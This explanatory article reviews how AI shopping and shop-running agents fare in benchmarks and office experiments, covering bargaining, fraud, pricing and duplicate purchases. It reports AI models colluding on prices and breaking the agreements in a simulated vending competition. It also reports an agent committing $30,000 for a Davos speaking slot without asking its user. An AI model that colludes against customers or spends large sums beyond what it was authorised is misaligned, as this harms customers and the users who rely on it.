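Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the 18 models at bargaining and avoiding fraud, but it finished with less than a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's money. Closing assets depend on how much an agent sells as well as how well it buys, so a high balance is poor evidence that any particular purchase was sensible. Five runs are also too few to separate models with similar balances. GPT-5.5's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of ¥616,000.

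The bargaining scores are more informative about price. Accepting every opening quote would score about 50%. If each model had bargained with Ridge Express as well as it did on average, Claude Opus 4.7 would have paid about ¥120 per unit, and Kimi K2.6, which had the lowest score, 60%, would have paid about ¥141.

Agents placed 8,647 repeat orders, each for an item they had already bought from the same honest supplier. Fan and colleagues measured how far the price of each repeat order was above the lowest price the agent had already paid, then made the same comparison with the prices shuffled. For 16 of the 18 models, the actual sequence was worse than a random one, so they tended to pay more as the year went on. The team didn't record suppliers' opening quotes for repeat orders, so some suppliers may have started at higher prices.

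Poor record-keeping may also have contributed. The simulation doesn't show an agent its past deals, and it removes old messages once the conversation gets too long. The agent can save up to 20 notes, but only 2.1% of all actions involved them. An agent that bought the same groceries every week could also lose track of past prices, unless the shop kept the price history for it.

About a quarter of the suppliers were dishonest. Some charged up to 50% more than an honest supplier would need, while others took the agreed price and sent faulty goods or only 60% to 70% of the order. Unlike the $6 candle in the fake-deal study, these offers were priced within the normal range. An attribute check would pass an order for goods that later proved faulty, because everything the agent could see when buying matched.

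Even a careful buyer might be cheated once, but 943 of the 1,141 deals that agents made with dishonest suppliers were for an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. The simulation makes this mistake easy, because it mixes stock from different suppliers and a rise in returns doesn't identify who sent the faulty goods.

Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, usually after the agent bought stock it couldn't sell. In one, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four shops in January and was bankrupt by May. Two of GPT-5.5's runs ended on day 17, before it had received any revenue. The agents spent 177 days overdrawn, and on 66 of those days they could have covered the shortfall by withdrawing money they had on the platform.

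The shop's balance is a poor measure of whether its customers were happy. GPT-5.6 Sol's high prices added about 4.5 percentage points to its return rate, and it paid ¥1.62 million in refunds, more than any other model. It still earned the most, because the extra revenue outweighed the refunds. A shop can profit from purchases that many customers regret, so an agent shopping for a household should be judged by a different measure.

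### A simpler business

*E-Commerce Bench* builds on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the current version lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs.

As in a real business, an agent in Vending-Bench loses the money it spends on drinks that nobody buys. But language models play the suppliers. Fan and colleagues object that this makes prices vary from run to run and lets a persuasive agent get deals that no real business would accept. A high balance might therefore reflect luck or unrealistic deals.

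Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, has also had models compete. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a simulated year in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same San Francisco street and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. The models also began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. If such an agreement held, it would raise the agents' profits at their customers' expense, so here too a larger balance wouldn't necessarily mean better service.

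### Alibaba.com's merchant tasks

A year-end balance combines thousands of decisions, which makes it hard to trace a loss to a particular mistake. A test from Alibaba.com, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace, breaks a merchant's work into 107 separate tasks, including buying stock, arranging freight, listing products and handling complaints. The company based the tasks on its own records, which include 1.6 million conversations.

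Kuo Zhang, the president of Alibaba.com, writes in *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* (2026) that the test judges the end state of the agent's work, such as whether a listing went live with the correct attributes. The best model completed 61.7% of the tasks. PYMNTS, a payments news site, identifies it as Claude Opus 5 and reports that 13 models were tested.

Agents struggled with landed cost, the price of goods plus freight and import duties. For example, a café chain that wants 1,000 mugs and has offers from two countries would need to compare the landed cost of each.

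| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 1,000 mugs | $4,000 | $4,400 |
| Freight | $900 | $400 |
| Duty on the price | $800 (20%) | $220 (5%) |
| Landed cost | $5,700 | $5,020 |
| Cost per mug | $5.70 | $5.02 |

Supplier A's mugs are listed at 40 cents less each but cost 68 cents more delivered. An agent that compared only the listed prices would choose the wrong supplier. Quantity also matters, because freight per mug usually falls as the order grows.

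According to Zhang, agents had trouble with calculations involving several changing figures. They also missed a suspicious payment detail in a thread of 300 messages, and made mistakes when documents in a dispute contradicted each other. These tasks require an agent to keep track of facts from many places, as it would when comparing unit prices across product pages.

Zhang doesn't say how many of the failures involved landed cost or how much money those failures would have lost. Alibaba.com also sells an AI agent for merchants, called Accio, so it has an interest in persuading businesses that agents are useful and that they can use its tests to decide which agents to trust. But the company has published the tasks, so other researchers can run them.

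No model was best at everything. The one that led on requests for quotes and market research fell behind on claims and on whether listings followed the rules. A merchant who went by overall score could therefore choose the wrong agent for buying stock.

### A real shop in an office

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the products and set the prices, and staff bought the goods. Andon Labs supplied the stock and filled the shelves.

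The agent was reasonably good at finding what people asked for. When someone wanted Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It was much worse at setting prices. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's largest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

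An attribute check would pass the purchase of the cubes, since they were what the customers had requested. Detecting the mistake would require comparing the purchase price with the resale price. A customer also offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop missed a profit of up to $85, and a test that scores only completed purchases would not detect this.

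The agent also sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. The drink was the right product, and $3 may be a normal price for it. Selling it there was a poor choice only because of the free Coke Zero nearby, which isn't on any product page.

The shop also lost money on discounts. The agent offered employees 25% off, although nearly all of its customers were employees. When an employee questioned this, the agent announced it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days.

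According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), the shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared later in the year. One of the most effective changes was to make the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The agent could also now see what it had paid for each item. These are ordinary shopkeeping habits, and the improvement suggests that some of the earlier bad pricing came from not looking things up.

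The improvement can't be attributed to these checks alone, because Anthropic also switched to newer models and rewrote the instructions, and employees had become less keen to press for discounts. The company also added a second agent as a manager, which cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds and doubled store credit, so it may not have helped.

Some buying decisions required knowledge unrelated to the product. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agents researched wholesale prices and were ready to agree on 400 pounds at 65 cents each, a sensible price in the middle of the range they had found. Then another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions.

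In this phase the agent couldn't pay for stock itself, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. The shop's better results therefore don't show how the agent would have done if it had ordered alone.

### Agents that buy from each other

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) removed that check. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee had a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and made 186 deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. The deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

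One employee's agent bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned. An attribute check would pass this purchase, and a rubric based on the buyer's tastes might score it very highly, because he had chosen that board before. A person would have known not to buy a second one. Whether a duplicate is a mistake depends on the product, since a household that already has a brand of coffee may well want more of it.

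An employee told another agent that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and bought them, explaining that they were the sort of odd thing it would like. The purchase followed the instruction and would pass an attribute check. Nobody can say whether it met the buyer's need, because the employee had deliberately let the agent decide what that need was.

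Anthropic ran the same market four times to compare stronger and weaker agents, and used only one version for the real exchange. In two of the versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus paid $2.45 less than Haiku as a buyer and got $2.68 more as a seller. These differences are sizeable, since the median price was only $12.

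One buyer wanted a bike of any kind and had up to $100 to spend. In two versions of the market, he bought the same broken folding bike from the same seller, for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. An attribute check would give both purchases full marks because each was a bike under $100, but the buyer would presumably prefer the lower price and the seller the higher one.

Asking the participants didn't reveal these differences either. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the two mixed versions and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance. People who know they want a snowboard still can't easily tell that a better negotiator would have got it for less.

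A good test would therefore compare the price an agent paid with what other agents paid for the same thing, and also ask the buyer, who alone can say whether it was worth having. *Project Deal* is unusual in collecting both kinds of evidence. However, its participants were volunteers from the company that makes Claude, spending money the company had given them. Almost half said they would pay for such a service, but people outside an AI company might be less enthusiastic.

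### A $30,000 speaking slot

Agents have also made expensive commitments outside experiments. CBS News, in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, retells a New York Times story about Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco technology start-up. He told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. CBS News doesn't say whether he paid.

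The speaking slot would pass an attribute check, because it was at the right event. Heyneman's instruction, as CBS News describes it, didn't mention money. He may have assumed that speakers don't pay. A human assistant would have called him as soon as a fee of that size came up, even if he hadn't set a budget, because very few people would want to find out about it afterwards.

The agent ran on software from Tasklet, a company that automates office work. Its founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. He also said his company doesn't recommend using agents for shopping yet because they are hard to trust. His warning deserves some weight, since he sells agents for a living.

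We can't tell from the speaking slot or the snowboard how often agents make such purchases. Newspapers report a $30,000 surprise but not the thousands of orders that may have gone smoothly. We do know that *Project Deal* had 186 deals, but Anthropic doesn't say how many left someone with something they didn't want. Such cases are more useful for finding mistakes that the benchmarks leave out, such as buying something the user already owns or spending a large sum without asking.

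Card companies are beginning to take on some of the risk. American Express has announced that it will protect eligible customers who use certain agents from charges caused by an agent's error. It will have to decide what counts as an error, and Heyneman's case would be difficult because the agent got him what he had asked for.
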